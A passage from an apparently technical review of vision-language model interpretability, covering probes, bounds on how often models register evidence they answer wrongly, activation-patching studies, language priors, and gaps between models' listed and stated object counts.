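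Newer models still do poorly on harder visual tests. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting tangled loops and matching silhouettes. People got 96.1% right, GPT-5.5 got 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. We can't tell from these scores whether the failures begin in the encoder or later, and outsiders can't probe these models to find out.

### How often the evidence was there when the model went wrong

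A probe that is right 99% of the time on a whole test set shows that the model usually registers the relevant information. But the photographs that the model gets wrong could be exactly the ones where it didn't. Veikherman and colleagues therefore estimate a different quantity. Let φ = 1 if the model's states contain enough evidence for the right answer and φ = 0 if they don't. They want

μ = P(φ = 1 | the model's answer is wrong),

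the share of errors in which the evidence was there. Nobody can observe φ directly, so they replace it with the verdict of a probe and count the errors in which the probe finds evidence for the right answer.

The study used 6,074 photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a collection in which people have marked objects and recorded their properties. Questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" came with 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes as options, listed in random order. The two models were LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For these questions, the probe has to find evidence both that the object is there and that it has the property in question.

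Their method, VELens, combines vocabulary projection with a trained probe. Take one visual token k on the traffic light at layer l, and sort the vocabulary by projection. Let r be the best rank that any spelling of "red" achieves (with or without a capital letter, and with or without a space before it). The score is the share of competing words that rank below it:

s_l(k) = (number of competing words ranked below r) / (number of competing words).

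With ten other colours in four spellings each, there are 40 competitors. If the best spelling of "red" ranks 900th in the whole vocabulary but ahead of 34 of the 40, the score is 0.85. This is better than looking only at the top few words, because "red" can be far down the list and still clearly ahead of "green". Averaging the scores for all the tokens on the object gives one number per layer, and a logistic regression turns these numbers into a yes or no. The regression is trained on the collection's labels, which record the colours an object has and some that it lacks.

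For the object itself, the ranks compare its name with all the other words in the vocabulary. The probe learns to distinguish tokens inside the marked region from those outside it. An older method, which measures the attention from "traffic light" in the question to each region, worked better here. Its ROC-AUC was 1.00 for LLaVA and 0.96 for Qwen, compared with 0.90 and 0.81 for the ranks.

The best combination, which used ranks for the property and attention for the object, reached 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. Attention from the question is an odd measure of what the visual tokens contain, since it depends on what the language model does after reading the question. But using it made little difference, because ranks alone reached 0.94 and 0.90.

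On LLaVA, the rank-based probe had ROC-AUCs of 0.97 for colour, 0.97 for material and 0.91 for shape, compared with 0.93, 0.94 and 0.83 for an ordinary linear probe on the full vectors. The two methods' scores were closer on Qwen. Shape was the hardest in every case, perhaps because a small patch of a table can show that it is red or wooden but not that it is round. A probe with a ROC-AUC this high can still be wrong about individual photographs. In the tests used to choose the settings, the colour probe for LLaVA had a ROC-AUC of 0.96 and an accuracy of 89%.

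The probe found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. If the probe's results are correct, these models usually registered the colour, material or shape they got wrong.

### Putting bounds on the estimate

Because the probe makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derive bounds on μ. They edit each photograph in two ways that should leave the right answer unchanged. One edit adds noise to the object, which makes the evidence weaker, and the other blurs everything except the object, which makes it stand out. Considering only the photographs that the model originally got wrong, let

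- a be the share of the original photographs in which the probe finds the evidence,
- n be the share of the noisy versions in which it does not find it,
- e be the share of the emphasised versions in which it finds it.

The theorem is that

1 − (1 − a)/n ≤ μ ≤ a/e.

Suppose the probe finds the evidence in 70% of the errors, misses it in 80% of the noisy versions and finds it in 90% of the emphasised ones. Then μ is between 0.625 (1 − 0.30/0.80) and about 0.78 (0.70/0.90).

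The lower bound on μ comes from the errors that lack the evidence, which are a share 1 − μ of all the errors. If the probe returns "no" for at least 80% of them, those verdicts make up at least 0.80 × (1 − μ) of the total. Only 30% of all the verdicts were "no", so 0.80 × (1 − μ) is at most 0.30, and μ is at least 0.625. The upper bound works the same way. If the probe returns "yes" for at least 90% of the errors that have the evidence, then 0.90 × μ is at most 0.70, and μ is at most about 0.78.

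With the real data, the lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The upper bound for LLaVA is about 95%, because emphasising the object hardly changed the probe's predictions.

The proof depends on two assumptions, which Veikherman and colleagues together call "probe dominance". The lower bound assumes that the probe outputs "no" at least as often when the evidence is truly missing from an ordinary photograph as on the noisy versions. The upper bound assumes that it outputs "yes" at least as often when the evidence is truly there as on the emphasised versions. Nobody can check either assumption directly, because that would require knowing φ.

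The first assumption has some support. Veikherman and colleagues chose a moderate noise level of 30%, at which a person can still identify the object. Many of the noisy photographs probably still give the model its evidence, so the probe gives a negative result less often than it would if the evidence were always gone, which makes the lower bound more conservative. At 90% noise, the probe found the evidence in only 10.4% of LLaVA's errors. The same formula would then have given a higher bound of about 83%, but noise that strong also destroys the right answer.

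Noise can remove misleading cues along with the evidence. A photograph of a fire engine at dusk may be so dark that the model registers a fire engine but not its colour. The tokens may still favour the word "red", because fire engines usually are red, and the probe may then return "yes" for red even though the model did not register the colour. Noise over the fire engine would also hide the type of vehicle, and the probe would return "no". In cases like this, the probe returns "no" less often on the ordinary photographs than on the noisy ones, which is the reverse of what the theorem assumes. If the probe in the invented example returned "no" in only 40% of the cases without evidence, the lower bound would be 1 − 0.30/0.40 = 0.25 instead of 0.625.

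The probe's ROC-AUC doesn't show whether the probe can detect that the right colour is missing from the model's states. Its test included no such cases, because nobody can label them. The negative examples were wrong colours on objects that people could see well enough to label, such as "green" for a red lamp. However, a model whose tokens favour "red" for every fire engine will often answer "red" too, and then the photograph isn't among the errors.

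The conclusion that the evidence was present in most errors can hold even if the assumption is partly wrong. The probe detected no evidence in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors. If it detects no evidence in more than about 31% of the cases where the evidence is missing, then most of the errors must still have had the evidence, since 0.156/0.312 = 0.5. For Qwen, the probe detected no evidence in 30% of the errors, so the same calculation requires a rate above 60%. The conclusion is therefore fairly safe for LLaVA and less safe for Qwen.

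The second assumption may also fail, because a probe probably detects faint evidence less often than evidence an editor has emphasised. If the assumption fails, μ would be higher than the upper bound, which would only strengthen the conclusion.

The labels are another source of doubt that the bounds don't cover. To get 11 colours, Veikherman and colleagues merged finer ones, so that beige and cream count as white, silver as gray and sand-coloured as yellow. Among the shapes, octagonal counts as triangular. If a model calls a beige sofa "brown", this counts as an error, but the probe, which was trained on the same labels, may well find evidence for "white". The model's answer would then seem not to reflect what the model registered, when it only departed from a labelling convention that the model wasn't given. The number of such errors is unknown.

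The results also cover only questions about a property of a single object. Questions such as whether the cat is to the left of the dog, or how many cars there are, depend on more than one region, and the method would need to be extended to handle them.

### Errors where the evidence is missing

If the estimates are right, the evidence was missing in about 16% of LLaVA's errors and 30% of Qwen's. The share may be much higher for other kinds of question. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) compares probes at successive stages of several models with the models' written answers. On photographs of everyday objects, probes on LLaVA-1.5's encoder scored 96.8%, probes on the state behind the response 91.0%, and the written answers 90.2%. For BLIP-2, an older model, the figures were 98.0%, 57.6% and 38.0%, so most of the loss came after the encoder. On questions about spatial arrangement, however, even the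 encoder probes scored poorly.

Negative results like this are harder to interpret than positive ones. Many probes average all the patches' vectors into one, which obscures what is at each location. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) changes only the readout, keeping the encoder the same, so that the probe can select the relevant patches before combining them. An encoder that seems to lack spatial information when probed by averaging may not seem to lack it when probed this way. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which probed 14 encoders, therefore treats scores near chance as a limit on what its averaging probes could recover, not as proof that the information was absent.

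A better encoder might also fail to help because the model lacks knowledge that the picture doesn't supply. To answer "In what country is this palace?", a model must recognise the palace and know where it is. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tried to separate these two requirements. They started with questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals, and removed every question that any of their four models could answer with a white canvas in place of the picture, which left 6,979 questions.

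For each question, they first checked whether the model recognised the subject. It had to say yes when asked whether the picture showed, for example, Mukden Palace, and no when asked about three similar but wrong names. A model that answered at random would pass one time in sixteen. If the model passed but got the original question wrong, they asked again with the name in the question. If it then answered correctly, it had the fact but had failed to retrieve it from the picture. If it was still wrong, they concluded that it lacked the fact.

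The most common outcome was usually that the model didn't know the fact it needed. This happened on 51% to 64% of the questions about plants and animals, depending on the model, and on about 37% of the others. The models failed to recognise the subject in 6% to 26% of cases, and in 13% to 21% they recognised it but answered correctly only when the question named it. So many errors on questions that need outside knowledge have little to do with vision, even though they look like failures to see.

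The percentages make the categories look more precise than they are. A model may recognise a moth well enough to reject three other names without having registered the details it needs to recall the right facts. Vo and colleagues describe their labels as the results of particular tests, not the true causes of each error. Veikherman and colleagues do not cover these questions in their analysis, and they point out that a wrong answer may reflect missing evidence, missing knowledge or a failure to combine the two.

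### Whether the probe did the work itself

The main objection to all such results is that a probe might succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the model registered. The probe might learn the task from the labels, using the model's vectors as little more than input, or it might rely on a cue that happens to correlate with the right answer.

Researchers have several good replies to the first worry, one of which is to keep the probe simple. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) trained probes to tell altered images from the originals. A more flexible probe scored at most 0.02 higher than a linear one, so decoding the information did not require a complex probe. The paper also kept both versions of each image in the same set, training or test, so that a probe could never train on one and be tested on the other.

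Another check is to shuffle the labels. The study of 3D reasoning retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to measure how well it could do by chance. A third check is to test probes on combinations they weren't trained on. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained probes to read the positions of points on a chart and held out 16 pairs of coordinates for testing. A probe that had only memorised its training pairs would have failed on them.

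Perhaps the most convincing check is to train the same probe on the model's input. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) did this for the slant of textured surfaces. The probe could predict about 3% of the variation in slant from the patches before the encoder's first layer, and more than 99% from the first layer onward. If the probe had been working out the slant itself, it should have done nearly as well with the patches. Fu and colleagues rule out the same explanation by using untrained readouts, which can't have learned the task.

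None of these checks deals with the second worry. If a cue goes with the right answer throughout a collection of photographs, a simple probe can rely on it and still do well on held-out photographs and better than a probe trained on shuffled labels. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found a case of this when they trained a probe on easy pairs of circles, which were far apart or overlapped a lot. The probe did poorly on circles that nearly touched. It would have scored well on a test made up of easy pairs, while relying on something that doesn't settle whether two circles overlap. A probe trained on the nearly touching circles also worked on the easy pairs, which the researchers took as evidence that it hadn't merely fitted its training data.

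A result from Vo and colleagues may be another case. They trained a probe to tell whether a model had failed to recognise something because the picture was too poor or because it had no knowledge of the thing. The probe scored 97.0 on a measure where guessing gives 31.4. But the researchers had made the poor pictures by blurring them, compressing them and adding noise, and had left the others untouched, so a probe that detected only blur and noise could score just as well.

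The language model can also add cues of its own. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues found that a language model can enrich weak visual features as it processes them. This can make faint evidence easier to read, but it could also add "yellow" to the tokens of a banana that the encoder registered only as a banana. Researchers who probe the language model's layers, including Veikherman and colleagues, can't easily distinguish these two effects.

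The noise test helps somewhat here, because it shows that the probe's output depends on the object's pixels. As the noise rose from nothing to 90%, the share of LLaVA's errors in which the probe detected the evidence fell from about 85% to 10%. But noise hides an object's colour and its identity together. A sharper test would change only the colour, turning the fire engine green but leaving it recognisable. The probe's output would then show whether it depends on the colour in the image (green) or on the usual colour of fire engines (red).

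## Testing whether registered information shapes the answer

Finding "red" in a model's internal states doesn't show that this information affects the answer. Activation patching can test this by copying internal states from one run of the model into another. Three studies from 2026 used it on questions that models often get wrong, and their conclusions seem to contradict one another. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which states they copied and where they put them.

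### Patching a traffic light, step by step

Two photographs of the same street differ only in the lamp, which is red in one and green in the other. The photographs are the same size, so each visual token corresponds to the same patch in both. The model gets the same question with each photograph, "What colour is the light?"

The researcher first runs the model on the green photograph, called the donor, and saves the vector at every position after every layer. Next she runs it on the red photograph, the receiver, and records the scores for "red" and "green". Then she runs the model on the red photograph again, but after layer 12, say, she overwrites the vectors of the lamp's tokens with those from the green run. She changes nothing else, and the remaining layers run as usual. If the answer changes from "red" to "green", the information in those vectors at that layer affected the answer.

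The patch may also have an effect without changing the answer. Let

m = s_green − s_red

be the margin between the two scores. Suppose the patch raises m from −3 to −1. The odds of "red" over "green" fall from about 20 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, and the model still says "red". A study that counts changed answers records no effect here, while one that measures the margin records a shift of 2.

If she copies the vectors at every position, the later layers receive no information from the red photograph, so the model must answer as it did for the green one. This is true at any layer, so a success doesn't show which layer matters.

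If the researcher copies only the last position, where the answer comes from, the effect has to grow with depth. Before the first layer the patch does nothing, because the last token of the prompt is the same in both runs, and after the top layer it reproduces the green run's scores exactly. The effect of copying all the visual tokens has to shrink with depth. Copying them before the first layer is equivalent to swapping the photographs, while copying them after the top layer does nothing because no later layer reads them. Since the results at both ends are known in advance, she is looking for the depth at which the influence passes from the image positions to the later ones.

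The donor image also has to suit the answer the researcher is looking for. States copied from an image of a green light can change the answer from "red" to "green", but there is no reason to expect them to change it from "green" to "red".

A failed patch can mislead if the model holds the same information in several places, because the unpatched copies may keep the answer from changing. A successful patch can also mislead, because a mixture of two runs may be unlike anything the model normally computes, and almost any large disturbance might then change the answer. Researchers check for this by inserting random numbers of the same overall size.

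### Three results that seem to conflict

POPE is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) applied vocabulary projection to the last position of the prompt and looked for POPE errors in which the right answer had ranked first at some middle layer. It had done so in 74.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors, 91.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and 68.5% of InternVL3-8B's. Zhang then patched single positions in these layers, which changed almost no answers. Zhang concluded that the models encode the right answer in their middle layers but that this encoding has no causal role in their final answers.

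Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, using pictures of familiar things in altered colours, such as a blue banana. For 100 pictures in each of nine models, they copied internal states from a run on the ordinary picture (a yellow banana) into a run on the altered one. Copying the states at every position switched the answer from the visible colour to the usual one in 60% to 84% of cases. Copying only those at the image positions switched it nearly as often in most models.

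Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of pictures that differ by an edited count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they copied the activations at only the last prompt position from the run on the edited picture into the run on the ordinary one. This had almost no effect until late in the model's 36 layers.

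| | Zhang | Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Is an object present? | What colour is it? | How many parts does it have? |
| Donor | A different item with the opposite true answer, answered correctly | Ordinary version of the picture | Edited version of the picture |
| Receiver | An item answered wrongly | Altered version | Ordinary version |
| Positions | One at a time: start marker, last visual token or last text token | All, image only, text only or last only | Last only |
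| Layers | Middle | Near the point where the visible colour overtakes the usual one | Each in turn |
| Measure | Switch to the receiver's right answer | Switch to the usual colour | Shift in the margin towards the edited count |
| Result | 0 of 50, 0 of 44, and at most 1 of 50 | All 60–84%, image 51–84%, text 0–2%, last 0–1% | 0.067 before layer 27, 0.223 after it, 0.301 at the top |

### How far the designs explain the disagreement

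Zhang's patches could hardly have succeeded. In a traffic-light version of the test, the model answers "green" for a red light. The patch copies in the model's state from a donor, a green light that the model correctly labels "green", and counts as a success only if the answer changes to "red". Even if the copied state completely controlled the answer, the model would still answer "green". Zhang excluded donors with the same true answer as the receiver, which here would be other red lights, because they might simply imprint that answer. But a state that affects the model's answer would be expected to imprint its own answer when copied.

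The choice of token positions made success even less likely. The start marker comes before the image, so under a causal mask its vector is the same in every run, and copying it changes nothing. The last visual token is only one of hundreds, so copying it was unlikely to change much.

At least in LLaVA, the signal that Zhang tested may also reveal little about what the model had registered from the picture. It appeared in 95% to 100% of the wrong "no" answers and in under 5% of the wrong "yes" answers. A model whose middle layers favoured "yes" whatever the picture showed would produce this pattern, since "yes" is the right answer whenever "no" is wrong. In LLaVA, wrong "no" answers made up 74% of the errors, almost exactly the share of errors that had the signal. When Zhang added LLaVA's middle-layer scores to its final ones, about 86% of the wrong "no" answers became right and none of the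 wrong "yes" answers did, as expected from a general push towards "yes". Qwen fits this explanation less well. Zhang's counts imply that 18 of its 42 wrong "yes" answers had the signal, which also conflicts with the figure of under 5%.

Zhang found one exception by patching attention heads separately. In InternVL3, copying in the output of a single layer-20 head from a donor run corrected 13 of 50 answers, and 16 of 50 in a second sample. Copying the neighbouring head's output corrected none. Replacing the first head's output with random numbers of the same size corrected 7 answers, and replacing it with zeros corrected 5, so some of the effect may have come from removing whatever the head normally adds. The copied output is very unlikely to have supplied the right answer, because the donor run's own answer was the opposite.

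The headline figure of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues is also weaker evidence than it looks. When they copied every position, the rest of the computation ran on the yellow banana alone, so the model had to answer as it would for a yellow banana. Their comparison of positions is much more informative. In seven of the nine models, copying the image positions alone produced at least 97% of the full effect. It produced 70% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and 81% in the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2. The visible colour overtook the usual one later in these two models than in the other seven, so the researchers patched them at a greater depth, where some of the colour information had probably already moved into the text positions.

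Copying the last position alone switched at most 1% of answers, even though the patches were made near the depth where vocabulary projection shows "blue" overtaking "yellow" at that position. Later layers presumably drew again on the image tokens, which still carried the blue. This supports Zhang's general idea better than Zhang's own patches do, because here the donor did carry the answer the researchers were looking for. A word that ranks first at the last position halfway through the model may have little influence on the final answer.

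The late effect that Zhou and colleagues found fits the same account. In layer 27, about three-quarters of the way up the model, the attention step, in which the last position draws on other positions, added 0.160 to the margin, and the step after it added nothing. Information about the edited count therefore seems to reach the last position at that layer. Before that, it must have been elsewhere, most likely in the image tokens, which Zhou and colleagues did not patch. Their conclusion that only late states move the answer holds for the last position, but it doesn't show that image tokens in early layers have no effect.

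The task may also matter. A banana's colour is available in any token that covers the banana, while counting legs requires combining information from several regions, which may take more layers.

### What the patches leave open about errors

These results agree fairly well about where visual information has its effect, but they provide less evidence about whether it has any effect when the model answers wrongly. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues could see a switch only where the model had first answered "blue", so their patches show that the image tokens produced correct answers. When a model already calls the blue banana yellow, patching in states from a yellow banana can't reveal whether the blue had any influence. They found no switches from "yellow" to "blue" among 900 patched samples and took this as evidence that the influence runs one way, but states from a yellow banana contain no information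 about blue that could cause such a switch.

The counting experiment comes closer, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right count for only 6 of the 197 edited pictures. A patch at the top layer reproduces the edited picture's scores, so the figure of 0.301 is the average effect of the whole edit on the margin. An effect of that size multiplies the odds of the edited count by e^0.301, or about 1.35. If "2" was 20 times as likely as "3" for the ordinary ostrich, the third leg would reduce that to about 15 times. On average, the model used the information, but far too little to change its answer. The same average could also come from a few pairs with a large effect and many with none.

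A better test would start with errors in which a probe finds the right answer, such as a red light that the model calls green. The researcher would edit each photograph to make the light blue, then copy the light's tokens from the run on the edited photograph into the run on the original. If the registered red had been influencing the answer, but too weakly to determine it, the score of "red" should fall relative to "green". If it had no influence, the difference between the two scores should not change.

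She would repeat this at every layer, for the lamp's tokens, for all the image tokens and for the text positions. She would also run the same patches on photographs the model gets right, to confirm that the method can detect an effect where there is one. None of the three studies did this.

### Directing attention to the object

Veikherman and colleagues tried a different intervention on the errors their probe had already sorted. They increased the attention from every text token to the visual tokens inside the object's marked outline, at every layer. In one photograph, this changed the answer about an object's material from "wood" to the correct "glass". Overall, it corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of those in which it had not.

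The difference is what we would expect if the probe had identified information that the model could use but hadn't. It is also a useful check on the probe, because the intervention doesn't depend on the probe being right. Some of the 12% may be luck. A model that switched to another colour at random would be right one time in ten, and one that switched to another of the five shapes at random would be right one time in four. In other cases the probe may have missed evidence that was there.

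This comparison is limited because the researchers didn't assign evidence to photographs at random. Photographs with detectable evidence may also show larger or clearer objects, and any help would work better with such objects. The intervention also failed to correct about three-quarters of the errors with evidence. Either it was too crude to help, or many of these errors had a cause other than a lack of attention.

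*Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* develops the idea that misdirected attention causes errors. In its examples, LLaVA-1.5 attends to the right region but also spreads much of its attention over the background. The proposed method stops text tokens from attending to visual tokens that seem irrelevant, but still lets visual tokens attend to one another. It judges relevance by how a visual token's attention varies across layers. Tokens with a few strong peaks count as important, and those with an even spread count as distractions.

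Blocking the selected tokens raised LLaVA's accuracy from 55.6% to 60.5% on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and from 47.0% to 50.1% on a counting test. Blocking the same share of tokens at random gave 55.7% and 45.6%, so the choice of tokens mattered. A separate analysis in the same paper reports 61.6% and 50.3%, but it counts a question as correct if any one of several masks led to the right answer, so some of that gain would come from having several tries.

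The paper's blocking experiments also show that attention is a rough guide to what a model uses. Blocking up to 90% of the visual tokens, starting with those given the least attention, barely changed accuracy. Blocking the 10% given the most attention more than halved accuracy on a test of reading text in images.

But attention weights alone can't show that a model used a particular piece of information, because a token's weight determines only how much of its vector an attention head passes on, not what the vector contains. Suppose a head at the end of the question puts 60% of its weight on the image tokens for a lamp. The vector it takes from them may carry the lamp's shape but not its colour, and even if it carries the colour, later layers may not use it or may cancel it out. A head with only 2% of its weight on the lamp could affect the answer more, if the vector it passes on is large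 and later layers respond to it strongly.

In tests by Veikherman and colleagues, attention from an object's name located the object almost perfectly, but attention from a colour, material or shape word was a much poorer guide to whether the object had that property. Its ROC-AUCs were between 0.69 and 0.83, well below those of their vocabulary-based probe. In Zhang's experiment, the head that changed InternVL3's answers put 0.3% of its attention on visual tokens and 96% on its own position, so a search for important heads based on their attention to the image would have missed it.

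Even the claim that models attend to the right part of the image depends on how one measures attention. In the study of adaptive information flow, the 20% of visual tokens with the highest attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B included 28.8% of the tokens on small objects and 21.2% of those on large ones. The paper presents this as a sign that models can reasonably see the objects, but a random 20% of the tokens would include about 20% of those on any object.

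### Competition with language priors

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues prefer the explanation that the language prior outweighs the visual information. They compared pictures for which a model's answer followed the image with pictures for which it followed the prior. Probes about a tenth of the way through the model's layers detected the visible colour with nearly equal confidence in both groups, and the difference was less than 0.03 in each of seven models. They also measured how far a model's internal states for the altered picture lay from those for the ordinary one. This distance was barely better than chance at predicting whether the model would get a particular picture right (ROC-AUC 0.528).

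They report that the gap between the two colours' final scores does predict success across models, with a rank correlation of 0.847. That is close to true by definition, because the model outputs the word with the highest final score. The comparison of successes and failures is stronger evidence, since it suggests the failures didn't begin with a weaker record of the colour.

Zhou and colleagues studied a similar conflict between visible and familiar counts by training a probe on the last position at each layer. When the model ended up giving the familiar count, the probe still gave the visible count a probability above 50% at some middle layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. These figures use the most favourable layer for each picture, so they are probably somewhat too high.

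If the contest takes place in the language model, changing only the language model should help. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned only the language layers of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen on edited pictures, which raised accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2%. When they put only the new middle layers into the original model, accuracy was 24.3%. Putting in the last 14 to 20 layers instead produced most of the improvement. But the training and test pictures came from the same benchmark, so the new layers may partly have memorised the answers.

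Nooralahzadeh and colleagues made a smaller change without retraining. They averaged the difference between a model's states for altered and ordinary pictures, then added this vector at every position during a run. In InternVL2, this raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.4 percentage points at layer 3, but by 0.3 points or less at layer 26, near the point where "blue" overtakes "yellow". The best gains across the three models they tried were 2.0 to 3.8 points. All the test pictures had unusual colours, so a general push away from usual colours could account for some of the gain. Such a push might also make the model worse at describing ordinary bananas.

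In two of the three model families, the larger version followed the image more often. InternVL2 favoured the visible colour for 58% of altered pictures at 8 billion parameters and 87% at 26 billion. Qwen2-VL rose from 75% at 7 billion to 96% at 72 billion, while LLaVA-1.5 stayed at 91% at both 7 and 13 billion. So the prior's influence is not fixed, but results from these older open models don't establish how often it still overrides the image in the leading models of late 2026.

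### Mismatch between visual and textual representations

A language model might also fail to use visual information because the information arrives in a form the model can't interpret. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that images and words organise the same concepts differently and that making models larger won't remove the difference.

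Gideoni and colleagues ask when a linear map could turn the visual vector for every concept into its textual vector. Such a map exists if and only if every linear relation among the visual vectors also holds among the textual ones. For example, if the visual vector for "zebra" is the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes", the textual vector for "zebra" must also be the sum of the textual vectors for "horse" and "stripes". To compare visual and textual vectors, they collected pictures for 746 concepts and tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text models placed the right concept among their ten best candidates more than 75% of the time, and vision models did so less than 45% of the time.

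The result doesn't rule out a linear map. The analogies hold only approximately, and a linear map can fit any set of concepts exactly as long as none of their visual vectors is a weighted sum of the others. In practice, a map learned from some concepts also needs to work for new ones. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by training a LLaVA model whose encoder had learned to classify images without captions. They removed every example of certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, from the data that paired images with text. The encoder could already recognise these things and the language model had already learned the words, but nothing in the training had connected the two. The model named the missing concepts in 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% when the training data included them.

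This is fairly direct evidence that a model can register something and be unable to report it because its two halves don't match. However, the test gave credit only for the name. One model described a pizza as "a large, round pie with a crust", which counted as a failure even though the description clearly used the picture.

To test whether the same mismatch causes familiar failures, Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 LLaVA models with different encoders. Models whose encoders were better aligned with the language model did better on four tests of known weaknesses, including the overlapping circles and the animals with an extra leg. On two tests of reasoning, alignment made almost no difference. The encoders had been trained differently, though, and the training that made an encoder better aligned may also have made it better at these tasks for other reasons. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge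 they haven't shown that repairing the alignment reduces the failures.

Misalignment is a plausible explanation when a model can't name what its encoder distinguishes, or can't match two shapes that have no names, but it is a poor explanation for the blue banana. Even in some runs that end in "yellow", vocabulary projection finds "blue" ranked above "yellow" inside the language model, so the colour has already been translated into something close to a word. Misalignment is also a poor explanation for many of the errors that Veikherman and colleagues studied, because their probe searches the visual tokens for the right word. Misdirected attention and competition with the prior are better candidates for those errors, and both can contribute to the same error. If the question's tokens get little information about the lamp, even a weak prior towards "green" may determine the answer.

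## How registered evidence becomes a stated answer

Outsiders can't look inside the leading commercial models, but they can ask a model for the same information in two forms and compare the answers. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-6.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They treat reporting as a part of the visual task that produces its own errors.

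### Two counts in one response

Shi and colleagues generated 50 scenes, each with 121 to 200 small shapes of five kinds. They asked the model to list every shape with its kind and position, then state how many of each kind it had listed. For a scene with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed 173 items, each matching a different shape of the right kind to within 20 pixels. But the counts it stated at the end of the same response added up to 188.

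GPT-6.1 wrote an exact list for 20 of the 50 scenes and stated wrong counts in 19 of those 20. Sonnet 5.5 wrote an exact list for 39 scenes and stated wrong counts in all 39. (Sonnet often wrote "diamond" for a square standing on its corner, which Shi and colleagues accept as correct.)

One account describes reporting as a chain with four links: response, records, set and answer. Software decodes the response, which is the raw text, into records that each give one object's kind and location. It builds a set from the records, perhaps keeping only objects that a second run also lists, and then gets the answer from the set, for instance by counting the squares. In the scene with 173 shapes, the chain is correct as far as the set. The error appears only if someone takes the answer from the model's stated counts instead of from the set.

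Because both counts come from the same response, comparing them holds the image and the model's processing of it fixed. Shi and colleagues add up the errors for the five kinds of shape, with these averages per scene:

| | GPT-6.1 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts stated before the list | 10.84 | 35.02 |
| Lists in those responses, counted by code | 2.64 | 7.80 |
| Counts stated after the list | 10.10 | 18.52 |
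| Lists in those responses, counted by code | 1.60 | 5.42 |
| The same, accepting "diamond" for "square" | 1.60 | 0.42 |

Asking for the list first and counting its items with code cut the error by 85.2% for GPT-6.1 and 98.8% for Sonnet, compared with asking for counts first and using those counts. Asking three times and taking the median count cut it by only 23% for GPT-6.1 and about 1% for Sonnet.

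GPT-6.1's stated counts were almost as bad after it wrote the list as before. The text it had written then included a nearly perfect list, so any remaining error came as much from miscounting text as from misreading a picture.

Using code to count the objects a model lists doesn't always help. On photographs with about 44 objects of a single kind, it made no significant difference for GPT-6.1 or Sonnet. On drawn scenes with about 48 shapes of five kinds, it cut the error by 44% for GPT-6.1 and 98.5% for Sonnet. The number of kinds seems to matter more than the number of objects, although photographs and drawings differ in other ways too. On aerial photographs and document pages, the two models listed only 68% to 88% of the objects, so most of the error was in the lists before the code counted them.

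At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini produced lists of the dense scenes with missing kinds and repeated coordinates, and counting their entries with code nearly tripled the error. At its default setting, far fewer lists had these faults, but Gemini still got none of the 50 scenes exactly right.

### What an exact list shows

A language prior can't produce 173 correct positions, because in an image 1,024 pixels wide, an item placed at random has about a 4% chance of landing within 20 pixels of a shape of its own kind. So the model must have registered each shape's kind and position, and this information must have shaped the text. For a closed model, this test is about as close as an outsider can get to a probe, and it doesn't involve a trained classifier that might have learned the task itself.

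Shi and colleagues also checked whether the models lengthen their lists to match an expected total given in advance. On the drawn scenes, each one-unit increase in that total changed the length of GPT-6.1's and Sonnet's lists by at most 0.004 items. On one set of photographs, the change was 0.17 to 0.20 items.

But an exact list doesn't show that the model ever registered the number 173. The model can write the list one shape at a time, drawing on a few visual tokens and the items it has already written. No internal state has to represent the total, because the code adds up the items. Dretske's visitor similarly sees 28 people without counting them. So the model may not have registered any total for its stated answer of 188 to contradict.

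A faulty list shows even less about registration, because the model may have failed to register a missing object or may have registered it and skipped it. Some faults clearly arise while the model is writing the list. Gemini more often left out a shape's kind when the previous item was of the same kind. Asking it to scan the picture row by row, which mixes the kinds, cut its count error by 60%.

### Why outputs alone cannot settle which report is right

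If a model states one count and lists another, at least one of them is wrong. Let d be the stated total, l the length of the list and n the true number. Then

max(|d − n|, |l − n|) ≥ ½ |d − l|.

The totals 188 and 173 differ by 15, so at least one must be off by at least 8 shapes. We can't tell which from the difference alone. Shi and colleagues had drawn the scene, so they could say that the list was right.

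They also prove a more general result. Suppose that two situations differ in what the picture contains, but the model would produce the same outputs with the same probabilities in both. For example, one picture might contain an extra shape that the model never mentions. Any test that uses only outputs must then accept the model's report equally often in both situations, even if the report is accurate in one and inaccurate in the other. The same reasoning applies to judging which of two reports is more accurate.

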